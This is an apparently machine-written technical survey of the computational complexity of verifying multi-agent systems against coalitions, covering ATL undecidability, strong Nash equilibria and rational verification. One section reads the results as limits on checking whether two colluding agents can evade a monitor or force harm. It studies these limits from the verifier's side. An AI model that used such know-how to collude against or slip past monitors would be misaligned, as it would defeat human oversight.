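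Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, prove that no algorithm, including one that stops at some fixed depth, can solve this model-checking problem in general. Alur and colleagues had already announced the result, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, but nobody had published a formal proof for ATL.

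### A tape spread across possible runs

The proof starts from the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether the machine ever halts when it starts on a blank tape. Dima and Ţiplea turn any such machine into a concurrent game structure with three agents in which

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok

is true exactly when the machine never halts. The label "ok" is true everywhere except in an error state, so the formula means that agents 1 and 2 can avoid the error for ever.

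The structure has finitely many states, but the machine's tape can grow without limit, so no state can hold the whole tape. Instead, each possible run represents one small piece of it. The game begins on a main track, where signals p₁ and p₂ appear in alternate rounds, and agent 3 chooses the piece by deciding when to leave the track. Leaving before any signal gives the left border of the tape, leaving after a p₁ gives a cell, and leaving after a p₂ gives a separator between two cells.

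Agent 1 sees only p₁, and agent 2 sees only p₂. Once the game leaves the main track, neither sees any more signals, so all they have to go on is the number of rounds and the signals they remember:

| Piece of tape | p₁ signals agent 1 has seen | p₂ signals agent 2 has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Left border | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Separator 2 | 2 | 2 |
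| Cell 3 | 3 | 2 |

Any two neighbouring pieces look the same to exactly one of the agents. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator on its right, and agent 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell on its right.

The computation tree branches whenever agent 3 has a choice, and each level contains all the runs that could have occurred by a given round. Every second level, read from left to right, encodes the machine's configuration: the tape symbols, the head position and the internal state. The levels in between carry messages from one cell to the next.

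Suppose the head is on cell i, and the machine's rules tell it to write a new symbol, change its internal state from q to q′ and move right. The two agents simulate this step in two rounds:

1. In the run for cell i, agent 1 has to announce the change from q to q′ and the move to the right. The system then writes the new symbol in the cell. Any other announcement leads to the error.
2. In the same round of the run for separator i, agent 1 has to make the same announcement, because the two runs look the same to it. The separator stores the message.
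3. In the next round, agent 2 has to repeat the message in the run for separator i, or the error follows.
4. The run for cell i + 1 looks the same to agent 2, so it makes the same announcement there. The system puts the head on cell i + 1, with the machine in state q′.

For a move to the left, the agents swap roles. Where there is nothing to pass on, both must stay idle. Agent 2 cannot create a second head on another cell without causing the error, because it would have to make the same announcement in the run for the separator to the left, which holds no message.

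If the machine never halts, agents 1 and 2 have a winning strategy. Each simulates the machine privately and works out what to announce from the round number and the signals it has seen. If the machine halts, its rules give no next step for the cell under the head. Every action in the corresponding run leads to the error, so no strategy avoids the error in all runs. An algorithm that checks ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok for every structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

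The proof also shows why no fixed depth of nested beliefs is enough. In the run for cell 1, agent 1 considers the run for separator 1 possible. In that run, agent 2 considers the run for cell 2 possible, in which agent 1 considers the run for separator 2 possible, and so on. The chain grows as long as agent 3 can stay on the main track, and an action at one end can affect which actions are safe at the other.

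The problem is undecidable even when the input is a full table, the formula has one coalition operator, and each member of the coalition observes a single yes-or-no signal. The winning strategies are also simple, since each agent only has to run the machine for a known number of steps. Dima and Ţiplea attribute the difficulty to the way the two agents' observations interlock. They add that the construction still works if the coalition must know that its strategy will succeed.

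### What a verifier can still establish about collusion

If "ok" means that a monitor has raised no alarm, the formula is true when two agents can together evade the monitor forever. No algorithm can decide this for every system, although checking whether agent 1 or agent 2 could do it alone takes at most exponential time. No computable rule can always derive the answer for the pair from the single-agent results, because applying it to those results would decide the problem for every system.

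The problem is also undecidable for outcomes of the form F harm. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) credits this result to Gary Peterson, John Reif and Salman Azhar.

By our own argument, a verifier can always find a collusive strategy that forces harm if one exists, even though the problem is undecidable. Such a strategy must cause the harm within some fixed number of rounds. Otherwise, the harmless partial runs would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, and that tree would contain an infinite run without harm. For any fixed number of rounds, the coalition has only finitely many strategies, so a program can try every strategy for one round, then for two, and so on, until it finds one that forces harm.

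If no such strategy exists, the search may never end, and no improvement to the program can fix this for all systems. This is a problem for safety, because the verifier wants to confirm that no such strategy exists, written ¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F harm. The reverse holds when the question is whether the agents can evade a monitor forever. If they cannot, there is a number of rounds within which every strategy can fail, and a program can find that number. If they can, the program may be unable to confirm it.

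A limit on memory also makes the problem decidable, because it leaves finitely many strategies. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) reviews "natural" strategies, which are ordered lists of rules that pair a condition with an action. The conditions can refer to past events, and the formula limits the total size of the list. Model checking ATL with these strategies is PSPACE-complete. Passing such a check rules out only colluders whose strategies fit within the limit. In some systems, the verifier can instead check whether a single defender can prevent the harm (see "When checking one agent is enough").

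### Pooled and ordered observations

For agents with unlimited memory, the difficulty of checking a coalition depends on how its members' observations are related. The table covers formulas with a single coalition operator and models whose transitions are listed in full.

| Coalition | Cost of the check |
|---|---|
| One agent | EXPTIME-complete |
| Members that pool their observations | EXPTIME-complete |
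| Two members, one of which sees everything the other sees | At most doubly exponential time |
| Any number of members, ordered from most to least informed | Decidable, with at most one more exponential per member |
| Two members that each see something the other does not | Undecidable in general |
| All agents in the system | Linear time for F harm |

In the last row, every agent belongs to the coalition and the starting state is known. No outside agent can make an unexpected move, so the agents can agree on one run in advance and follow it by counting rounds. Their observations therefore don't matter, and the full-information result applies.

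In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) study coalitions whose members pool their observations. A virtual supervisor receives every member's observations and tells each member only what to do next, so members don't leave the coalition with knowledge they gained from one another.

In one example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, work for the same company. Each gets a short or a long task, and at most one of them gets a long task. After work, one of them has to do the shopping and the other collect their child. The shop closes early, so whoever has a long task cannot do the shopping.

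If Alice and Bob cannot communicate, no plan works. When Alice has the short task, Bob might have the long one, so she has to go shopping. For the same reason, Bob has to go shopping when he has the short task. If both have short tasks, both go shopping and nobody collects the child. With a supervisor, there is a plan that works.

Dima and colleagues prove that model checking with such coalitions is decidable, but they give no complexity bound. For a single coalition operator, we can derive a bound from the results above. The supervisor is in effect one agent that sees all the members' observations and chooses their joint actions, so the knowledge-set method applies and the check is EXPTIME-complete, as for a single agent.

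Their construction also handles goals that the coalition cannot observe. It records, with each knowledge set, which of the possible states come from runs that have not yet reached the goal. Once no such states remain, the coalition has certainly succeeded. The number of combinations of these two sets is still only exponential. Pooling can also be used to overestimate what the members could do separately (see "Sound checks that avoid examining every coalition").

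Members may instead keep their observations separate, as long as the members can be ordered from most to least informed. Berthon and colleagues call this hierarchical observation. If one agent cannot tell two states apart, no agent below it in the order can either. For example, a manager program might read everything in a clerk program's inbox, while the clerk sees nothing in the manager's. The agents in Dima and Ţiplea's proof don't meet this condition, because each sees a signal that the other misses.

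The order stops the chain of beliefs about beliefs. The manager knows everything the clerk has seen, so it can work out the clerk's next action and keep an ordinary knowledge set. The clerk does not know the manager's knowledge set but can track which sets are possible.

By our own argument, this gives an algorithm for two members, which solves a game whose positions are sets of knowledge sets. In each round, the coalition chooses one action for the clerk and, for each knowledge set the manager might have, one action for the manager. The opponents then determine what the clerk sees next. With n states there are 2ⁿ knowledge sets and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of knowledge sets, so the algorithm takes at most doubly exponential time. A third member, less informed than the clerk, would add another level of sets and another exponential to the time bound.

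*Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* shows that each additional group of players with its own information can force a further exponential increase in complexity. Berthon and colleagues conclude that model checking ATL* under hierarchical observation is decidable but nonelementary, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

They also prove that model checking remains decidable under weaker conditions. The order can depend on everything the agents have learned so far, not only on what they see now, and it can change during a run. Like the earlier algorithms, theirs evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. For each operator, only the members of the coalition have to be ordered, because the algorithm treats all other agents as opponents whose observations don't matter.

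### A fixed number of rounds

Checking two agents is decidable if the system stops after a fixed number of rounds, but it still appears to be harder than checking one. Researchers in planning under uncertainty have found the same gap for agents that face chance instead of opponents. In a Markov decision process, each step brings a reward, and the next state is random, with known probabilities that depend on the current state and the agents' actions. The problem is to decide whether the agents have a strategy whose expected total reward reaches a given threshold.

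In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues compare one controller with several controllers that share the same reward. They assume the number of rounds is smaller than the number of states. For one controller, the control problem is P-complete if it sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete if it has only partial observations. For two or more controllers with separate observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, even if their combined observations would reveal the whole state.

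A shorter paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), has a simpler proof for two controllers. The proof starts from the NEXP-complete problem of deciding whether an n-by-n grid has a valid tiling. The input lists the tile types, specifies which types may be next to each other horizontally and vertically, and fixes the type in the top left corner.

In the corresponding decision process, chance picks two positions on the grid, one bit at a time. Agent 1 learns the first position and agent 2 learns the second. Each then names a type of tile. The agents get a reward of −1 in any of these cases, and 0 otherwise:

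- The positions are the same, but the agents name different types.
- The first position is the top left corner, and agent 1 names the wrong type.
- The second position is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, and the two types may not be neighbours in that direction.

The process cannot store the positions, because the grid is exponentially larger than the input. It keeps only a few facts, such as whether the positions are equal so far, and updates them as each bit arrives.

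Neither agent knows the other's position, so each chooses its tile based only on its own. Its strategy is therefore a complete tiling of the grid. The first rule forces the two tilings to be identical, and the others force them to be valid. The agents can achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, picking the positions at random takes only 40 steps, but each agent's strategy must specify 1,048,576 tiles.

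The same construction works if an opponent, rather than chance, chooses the bits, because the agents can achieve an expected reward of 0 only by avoiding the penalty for every pair of positions. Deciding whether two agents can force an outcome within a fixed number of rounds is therefore NEXP-hard. If the number of rounds is at most the number of states, the problem is also in NEXP, because a program can guess both strategies and check every run.

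For one agent, the corresponding problem is in PSPACE. A program can explore the game on knowledge sets one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. It can choose the agent's action separately on each branch because different branches correspond to different histories of observations. This doesn't work with two agents, because agent 1 must make the same choice on all branches that look the same to it, and agent 2 has the same constraint but with the branches grouped differently.

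## Testing a given set of choices for profitable deviations by one agent or by many

The results so far concern what agents can force. The complexity of looking for profitable deviations is clearest in one-shot games, where all agents choose one action each at the same time and then collect their payoffs. Agents don't observe or remember anything during such a game, so any extra computation needed to check coalitions comes from the coalitions themselves.

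### The two tests

Suppose first that the profile gives every agent a definite action, with no randomising. To test whether it is a Nash equilibrium, the verifier goes through the agents one at a time:

1. Pick an agent and one of its other actions.
2. Work out the agent's payoff if it takes that action and everyone else keeps theirs.
3. Reject the profile if the payoff is higher than before. Otherwise, try the next alternative.

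The test for a strong Nash equilibrium goes through joint choices instead:

1. Pick any other joint choice of actions for the whole system.
2. Note which agents' actions differ from those in the profile.
3. Reject the profile if every one of those agents gets more than before. Otherwise, try the next joint choice.

The second test doesn't need a separate list of coalitions, because the verifier can treat the agents that changed their actions as the coalition. It can leave out any members that gain without changing their own action, since the remaining members all still gain.

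In the payment system with three agents, the profile "all hold" has seven alternatives. The Nash test covers only the three in which one agent presses alone. The profile passes because that agent doesn't gain in any of them. The strong test also covers the four in which two or three agents press. The profile fails this test because every agent that presses gains in those cases.

With k agents and d actions each, the Nash test checks k(d − 1) alternatives and the strong test checks dᵏ − 1. For 20 agents with two actions each, these numbers are 20 and 1,048,575.

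### Full tables and shorter descriptions

If the input is a table with one row for each joint choice, coalitions cause no difficulty, because the strong test takes a single pass through the table. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, show that a program can find all the Nash equilibria and all the strong ones using only logarithmic memory, which is enough to keep track of a few positions in the table.

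Large systems need a shorter format, which is often possible because most agents' payoffs depend on only a few others. In an example by Gottlob and colleagues, five friends each choose between a film and an opera. Mary, for example, cares only about what Robert does, and Robert only about what Frank does. Giving each person a small table takes 28 payoffs in total, while the full table takes 160. The game has four Nash equilibria, but only two are strong. In the other two, Frank and Pauline are at the opera together. Neither would gain by switching alone, but both would be happier if they went to the film together.

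With one table per agent, or with short programs that compute the payoffs, the Nash test still takes polynomial time because it needs only k(d − 1) payoff calculations. The strong test becomes coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a coalition and its new actions are a short certificate that a profile fails. Gottlob and colleagues prove that it is also coNP-hard, even if no agent has more than three actions or depends on more than three others, and even if the verifier already knows that the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Passing the single-agent test therefore doesn't make the coalition test easier in the worst case. (The test does take polynomial time if coalitions have a fixed maximum size, as "Sound checks that avoid examining every coalition" explains.)

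### Why the coalition test is hard

The proof starts from a Boolean formula and an assignment that makes it true, and asks whether every other assignment makes it true as well. A simplified version of one of Gottlob and colleagues' constructions has one agent for each variable, which picks "true" or "false", and a referee, which declares the formula "satisfied" or "refuted". The payoffs are as follows:

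| Agent | Gets 2 if | Gets 1 if | Gets 0 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable agent | the referee declares "refuted" | the referee declares "satisfied" | never |
| Referee | it declares "refuted" and the formula is false | it declares "satisfied" and the formula is true | its declaration is wrong |

If the formula is x ∨ y, both variables are true, and the referee declares "satisfied", everyone gets 1. A variable agent that changes its value alone still gets 1, and the referee gets 0 if it changes its declaration alone, so this profile is a Nash equilibrium. But if both variable agents switch to "false" and the referee switches to "refuted", all three get 2. No two of them can gain without the third. If the formula were x ∨ ¬x, no coalition could gain, because no assignment makes it false.

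For any formula, some coalition can gain exactly when some assignment makes the formula false. A fast coalition test would therefore give a fast way to decide whether a formula is always true.

The referee's payoff depends on every other agent, so its table would be exponentially large. Gottlob and colleagues therefore split the referee's work among many agents, arranged like a circuit. The formula consists of terms joined by "or". Each term has its own agent to evaluate it, a tree of further agents combines the results two at a time, and a "challenger" sits at the top. Each of these agents has an extra action, w, which can raise its payoff from 1 to 2. An agent in the tree gets 2 from w only if all its neighbours play w too, and a term's agent also needs its term to be false. No agent gains by switching to w alone, but they can all gain by switching together if the variable agents can make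 every term false at once.

### Does a stable profile exist?

A designer may also want to know whether a game has any stable profile. Gottlob and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete for Nash equilibria and Σ₂P-complete for strong Nash equilibria when agents don't randomise. Both upper bounds come from guessing a profile and then testing it. The bound is higher for strong equilibria because their test is in coNP.

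The Σ₂P-hardness proof adds agents whose payoff is always 1. These agents never gain from a deviation, so they never join a deviating coalition, and the values they choose for their variables stay fixed. A strong Nash equilibrium then exists only if these agents can choose values that keep the formula true whatever the other variable agents do. A further agent ensures that the formula is true in every equilibrium. When the formula is false, this agent wants to match the referee's declaration and the referee wants to avoid a match, so one of them can always gain by deviating.

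The complexity also depends on which agents interact. If the interactions form no cycles and each agent has its own payoff table, the coalition test takes polynomial time. If programs compute the payoffs, the test can be coNP-hard even without cycles, as in the referee game, where every variable agent interacts only with the referee. The table of results gives the complexity for agents that don't randomise.

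| Input | Nash test | Strong Nash test | Does a Nash equilibrium exist? | Does a strong one exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | Logarithmic memory | Logarithmic memory | Logarithmic memory | Logarithmic memory |
| One table per agent, no cycles | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One table per agent, any pattern | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂P-complete |
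| Payoffs computed by programs, no cycles | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂P-complete |

### Randomised strategies

If agents randomise over their actions, their payoffs become expected values. The check for profitable deviations by a single agent changes little, because the expected payoff of a randomised deviation is an average of the payoffs of definite actions. If no definite action improves the agent's payoff, no mixture does either.

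The same reasoning fails for coalitions, as *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium (Extended Version)* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2017) shows with a two-agent example. The following game has the same feature with simpler numbers. Each agent chooses red, blue or "out". If both stay out, each gets 1, and if only one stays out, both get 0. If both choose a colour, agent 1 gets 5 if the colours match, agent 2 gets 5 if they differ, and the other agent gets 0. No non-random joint choice makes both agents better off than staying out, but if each tosses a coin to pick a colour, each gets 2.5 on average.

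The verifier therefore has to consider infinitely many joint deviations. Gatti and colleagues prove that it can still test a profile in polynomial time if the input is a full payoff table and the number of agents is fixed. For each coalition, they imagine an extra player who picks one member and receives whatever that member loses by deviating. The coalition has a profitable deviation exactly when it can keep the extra player's expected payoff below zero, whichever member the extra player picks. By an earlier theorem, no member needs to mix more actions than there are agents, so the algorithm can try every small set of actions and solve a system of polynomial inequalities for each.

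The result depends heavily on the number of agents being fixed. With n agents, the proof treats the number of coalitions, 2ⁿ, as a constant, and the running-time bound includes a factor of m^(n²+n), where m is the number of actions per agent. This factor is m¹² for three agents and m¹¹⁰ for ten.

Gatti and colleagues also concluded that deciding whether a strong Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents, since a program could guess one and test it. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, found a gap in this argument. The program may be unable to write down its guess, because the equilibrium's probabilities may be irrational or fractions with exponentially many digits.

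They prove that, for three or more agents, the problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Liu and colleagues credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with proving in 2008 that the problem is NP-complete for symmetric games with two agents.

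The hardness proof encodes a system of equations in a three-agent game. The probabilities that agents 2 and 3 assign to their actions represent the unknowns. Agent 1 picks an equation and bets on whether its left side is above or below zero. If any equation fails, agent 1 can profit, so an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0 exists only if all the equations hold. Berthelsen and Hansen then add an option to leave this game, with payoffs chosen so that a strong Nash equilibrium exists exactly when the equations have a solution.

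A verifier can skip the coalition test if every Nash equilibrium of the game is known to be strong, but deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that is not strong is also ∃ℝ-complete. Berthelsen and Hansen show that this holds even for three agents whose payoffs always add up to zero. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists the question as ∃ℝ-hard for symmetric games in which agents only win or lose.

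These hard cases may be rare in practice. *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2013) proves that two agents can have a randomised strong Nash equilibrium only if the payoff pairs for the actions they mix all lie on a straight line. The colour game meets this condition because the two payoffs always add up to 5. If agent 1 gets 5.1 instead of 5 when both choose red, the randomised equilibrium shifts slightly and is no longer strong, because both agents can gain a little by changing their probabilities together.

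A similar condition holds for more agents. After a small random change to the payoffs, any strong Nash equilibrium that remains will almost certainly involve no randomising, so a program can find it by searching the table. This gives less assurance when a designer chooses the payoffs, because rules such as "divide a fixed sum" put them exactly on a line.

### Why strong Nash equilibria often do not exist

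Every game with finitely many agents and actions has a Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise, but many have no strong Nash equilibrium. Each agent belongs to many coalitions, and a change that satisfies one coalition can give another a reason to deviate. Gatti and colleagues generated two-agent games with 50 actions each from a standard collection. Only 9 of the 20 fully random games had a strong Nash equilibrium, and none of the 20 games about competing on price did.

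In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every outcome leaves a profitable deviation for one player or for both together. Liu and colleagues show that this remains true when a mediator draws an outcome at random and tells each player what to do. If the mediator sometimes tells a player to cooperate, that player does better by always defecting. If the mediator always tells both players to defect, both gain by cooperating.

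*Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) proves that contracts made before the game can change the payoffs so that joint cooperation becomes a strong Nash equilibrium, for any number of players. In the two-player version, where each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 1, a contract that makes each player lose 0.5 whenever it defects would be enough. A lone defector would then get 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would get by cooperating.

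The other option is to count only self-enforcing deviations, as in coalition-proof equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1987. A coalition's deviation is self-enforcing if the members' new choices are themselves a coalition-proof equilibrium of the smaller game the members play while everyone else's choices stay fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof because if both players switched to cooperation, each would want to defect again.

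Some games with three players have no coalition-proof equilibrium either, and Liu and colleagues prove that this remains true with a mediator. For intuition, suppose three agents divide a payment by majority vote. Whatever the division, some two agents together get less than the whole payment, and both can gain by agreeing to vote for a division that leaves out the third. Neither then wants to break this deal. The third agent could offer one of them more, but the definition lets only members of the coalition reconsider. The deal therefore counts as self-enforcing, so the original division is not coalition-proof.

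### Minimising what coalitions can gain

A test that every profile fails cannot help a designer choose between profiles. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the profile that gives coalitions the least to gain. They call it a minimum average-strong equilibrium, and it always exists. It is a probability distribution π over joint actions, from which a mediator draws, and it minimises

max_(S, â_S) (1/|S|) · Σ_(i∈S) E_(a∼π) [ uᵢ(â_S, a_−S) − uᵢ(a) ].

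Here S is a coalition, â_S is its new joint action, a is the joint action the mediator draws, and uᵢ is agent i's payoff. The expression in square brackets is member i's gain when the coalition deviates. The formula averages this gain over the members and takes the largest average any coalition can reach.

If the value is zero or less, no coalition has a deviation that makes every member better off. A positive value does not mean that one exists, because it may come from a deviation in which one member gains a lot and another loses. The members would agree to that deviation only if they could share the gains.

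In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the solution is to choose one player at random to defect while the other cooperates, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. A player who decides in advance always to defect expects 0.6, and if both players agree to cooperate, each gets 0.6. No coalition can therefore gain more than 0.1 per member, whereas two players who are both defecting could gain 0.4 each by agreeing to cooperate. The formula assumes that players decide whether to deviate before they hear from the mediator. A player who has already been told to cooperate knows that the other will defect, and gains 0.2 by defecting too.

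Computing this equilibrium is NP-hard for games with short descriptions, even approximately and even if the only coalitions are single agents. The difficulty comes from having to find the distribution from which deviating agents gain least, or lose most. In many such games, a program can efficiently find a distribution from which no single agent gains by deviating.

The time needed to check for deviations depends on how the agents' influences overlap. Liu and colleagues draw a graph that connects two agents if both affect the payoff of the same agent, possibly one of the two. The treewidth of this graph, t, measures how far it is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and N − 1 if all N agents are connected to each other. If each agent has up to A actions, no algorithm can run in time (A − ζ)ᵗ for any ζ above zero, even ignoring polynomial factors. This assumes the strong exponential time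 hypothesis, which states that no algorithm for the satisfiability of Boolean formulas with n variables is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The bound applies even if coalition size is limited to a constant.

Their algorithm comes close to this limit. It pits a "correlator", which picks joint actions, against a "deviator", which picks a coalition and its deviation. In each round, each chooses what would have done best against the other's past choices, with some random noise added. The average of the correlator's choices approaches the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T rounds.

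The algorithm avoids trying every joint action by dividing the agents into small overlapping groups arranged in a tree. It solves each group separately and then makes the solutions agree where groups overlap. With K groups and a list of C coalitions, the running time is proportional to T·C·K·Aᵗ⁺¹.

Suppose 20 agents stand in a row, and each agent's payoff depends on its own action and those of its neighbours. The treewidth is 2, so if each agent has two actions, the algorithm considers eight joint choices for each group of three adjacent agents instead of 1,048,576 for the whole row. In a payment system with 20 agents, every press can affect every payoff, so the treewidth is 19 and the method does not reduce the computation.

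The algorithm's speed also depends on C, the number of coalitions on the list. With 20 agents, there are more than a million possible coalitions, but only 210 if the list is limited to single agents and pairs. So even for a row of agents, the algorithm is fast only if the designer can keep the list short.

Measuring a coalition's gain by its members' average also affects the complexity. A criterion closer to strong Nash equilibrium would use the gain of the member who gains least. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this smallest gain is NP-hard even approximately, and even if the treewidth is 2 and the number of joint actions is polynomial in the number of agents. The problem stays hard even with the full payoff table written out, although the table makes the coalition test easy for a given profile in which no agent randomises.

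In experiments on small random games, Liu and colleagues found that some distributions from which no single agent could gain by deviating were almost as resistant to coalitions as the best possible one. Standard learning algorithms, in which each agent adapts to improve its own payoff, did not find these distributions. In larger random games, where the experiments covered only single agents and pairs, coalitions could gain more by deviating from the learned strategies as the number of agents grew.

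## Stable behaviour when agents have goals over time

In many systems, an agent's success depends on a whole run, not the result of a single choice. Each agent then has an LTL goal, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", and wins if the run satisfies it and loses otherwise. Rational verification determines which properties the system will have if the agents' strategies form an equilibrium.

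*Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, 2020) describes a file-sharing network. In a simplified version, two clients each hold a file, and in every round each can upload one packet of its file or do nothing. Each client's goal is to receive the other's whole file. If both upload in every round, both achieve their goals, so neither can gain by changing strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium, but so is neither client ever uploading, because a client that starts uploading alone still receives nothing.

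A property can therefore hold in some equilibria and fail in others, so the verifier has two questions to ask about a property φ:

- **E-Nash:** does φ hold on the run of at least one Nash equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does φ hold on the runs of all Nash equilibria?

For "both files arrive", the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no. (Terminology varies. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) reserves "rational verification" for problems in which one player represents the system, and treats E-Nash as a question about whether a constrained equilibrium exists.)

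### The cost of finding an equilibrium

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that E-Nash with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete for both explicit and succinct input. A-Nash is also 2EXPTIME-complete, because φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when ¬φ holds in none. Checking an LTL formula on all runs of a system, without determining which runs are stable, takes only polynomial memory.

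The difference arises because agents that see one another's past actions can threaten to respond to deviations. With such agents, a run can come from a Nash equilibrium exactly when, at every step, the other agents could still keep any losing agent from its goal if it acted differently. So even checking for deviations by single agents requires asking whether a coalition of all the others can stop the deviator. That is an ATL* ability question, and answering it can take doubly exponential time.

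The proof that E-Nash is this hard starts from the problem of deciding whether some program satisfies an LTL specification φ whatever its environment does. Gutierrez and colleagues use a construction with four agents, which also works for LTL goals:

- Agent 1 controls the program's variables and has the goal φ.
- Agent 2 controls the environment's variables and has the goal ¬φ.
- Agents 3 and 4 both win if φ is true. Otherwise they play matching pennies, in which each shows heads or tails. Agent 3 wins if the coins match, and agent 4 wins if they differ.

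If φ is false, whichever of agents 3 and 4 is losing can win by turning its coin over, so the profile is not an equilibrium. So in every equilibrium, φ is true and agent 2 cannot make it false, which means agent 1's strategy satisfies φ against every environment. Conversely, if agent 1 has such a strategy, any profile that includes it is an equilibrium.

Adding the two coin players to a system also reduces E-Nash to the simpler question of whether any Nash equilibrium exists. The new system has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies φ. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) treats this existence question as central and reduces rational verification to it.

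Simpler goals make E-Nash easier to solve. In GR(1), a fragment of LTL, every formula means that if certain conditions each hold infinitely often, then certain others do too. An example is "if requests keep arriving, replies keep going out". For agents with GR(1) goals, Gutierrez and colleagues prove that E-Nash is PSPACE-complete when φ is any LTL formula, and solvable in polynomial time when φ is also in GR(1) and the number of agents is fixed. But with private observations and LTL goals, the problem is undecidable even for explicit input.

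### Testing a known profile

A designer who already has the agents' programs does not need to search for an equilibrium and can test the one profile instead. Suppose each program is a finite-state machine. To test an agent that loses under the profile, the verifier does the following:

1. Combine the game with the other agents' machines into a product, whose states record the state of the game and the internal state of each machine.
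2. Search the product for a path that satisfies the agent's goal.
3. Report a profitable deviation if there is such a path.

This works because only the tested agent still has choices in the product, so each path is something the agent could do. The product can be exponentially large, but the search needs only polynomial memory because it can generate states as needed.

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the test is PSPACE-complete for goals that a run satisfies after finitely many steps, and the same argument works for LTL. The problem is hard even with one agent. Suppose the agent controls all the variables of a formula φ and one more variable, p. Its goal is "φ and p", and its current strategy keeps every variable false, so it misses the goal. The agent can gain by changing its strategy exactly when some run satisfies φ, and deciding whether such a run exists is PSPACE-complete.

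The same search works for a given coalition. The product then contains only the outsiders' machines, and the verifier looks for a path on which every member wins. If the members see everything, they can follow the path together, because the outsiders' machines determine all the other moves.

By our own argument, checking every coalition also takes only polynomial memory. A program can go through the coalitions of losing agents one at a time. It needs one bit per agent to mark the current members, and it can reuse the same memory for each search. The test for a strong Nash equilibrium is therefore PSPACE-complete, like the test for a Nash equilibrium.

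In one-shot games given by short descriptions, the Nash test takes polynomial time and the strong test is coNP-complete. With goals over time, however, searching for one agent's deviation is already so hard that choosing a coalition as well does not raise the complexity class. It can still greatly increase the running time, because the strong test may need a separate search for every coalition of losing agents. A program can merge these searches into one by adding a first step that picks the coalition, but this makes the product correspondingly larger.

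Finding a strong Nash equilibrium is also in 2EXPTIME, according to Gutierrez and colleagues. In their proof, they build one automaton for each coalition of losers, to check that the agents outside it could punish it, and then combine the automata. We think the proof has a gap, because when agent 1 departs from the plan, the response agent 3 needs may depend on whether agent 2 is secretly helping agent 1, and agent 3 may be unable to tell.

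The result still holds, but our argument for it is different. An automaton can read a complete strategy profile, written as a tree of all possible histories, and check every coalition against that same profile. The automaton needs exponentially many states, and deciding whether it accepts at least one tree takes time exponential in the number of states.

### The core

*The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) argues that Nash equilibrium makes little sense when agents can only win or lose. A strategy profile is an equilibrium as long as no losing agent can win by changing only its own strategy, however many agents lose. The file-sharing network in which nobody uploads is an example.

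*Cooperative Concurrent Games* therefore uses a concept from cooperative game theory, the core. It assumes that agents can make binding agreements, and that outsiders may react to a coalition's deviation instead of carrying on as before. A coalition C has a beneficial deviation from a profile if

- every member of C loses under the profile, and
- C has a joint strategy with which every member wins, whatever the other agents then do.

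The core is the set of strategy profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation. A coalition C has a beneficial deviation if all its members lose, meaning that the current profile does not achieve their goals, and if they have a joint strategy that achieves all their goals whatever the other agents do. If γᵢ is agent i's goal, the second condition is the ability formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩⋀_(i∈C) γᵢ. This formula does not depend on the other agents' current strategies, so whether a profile is in the core depends only on which agents lose.

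ATL* can therefore express questions about the core, although it cannot express the existence of a Nash equilibrium. Some profile in the core satisfies φ exactly when the following formula is true, where Ag is the set of all agents:

⋁_(W⊆Ag) [ ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩( φ ∧ ⋀_(i∈W) γᵢ ∧ ⋀_(j∉W) ¬γⱼ ) ∧ ⋀_(∅≠L⊆Ag∖W) ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩ ⋀_(j∈L) γⱼ ]

The formula is true if and only if there is a set W of agents such that exactly the agents in W win on some run satisfying φ, and no coalition L of the losers can force all its members' goals to be met.

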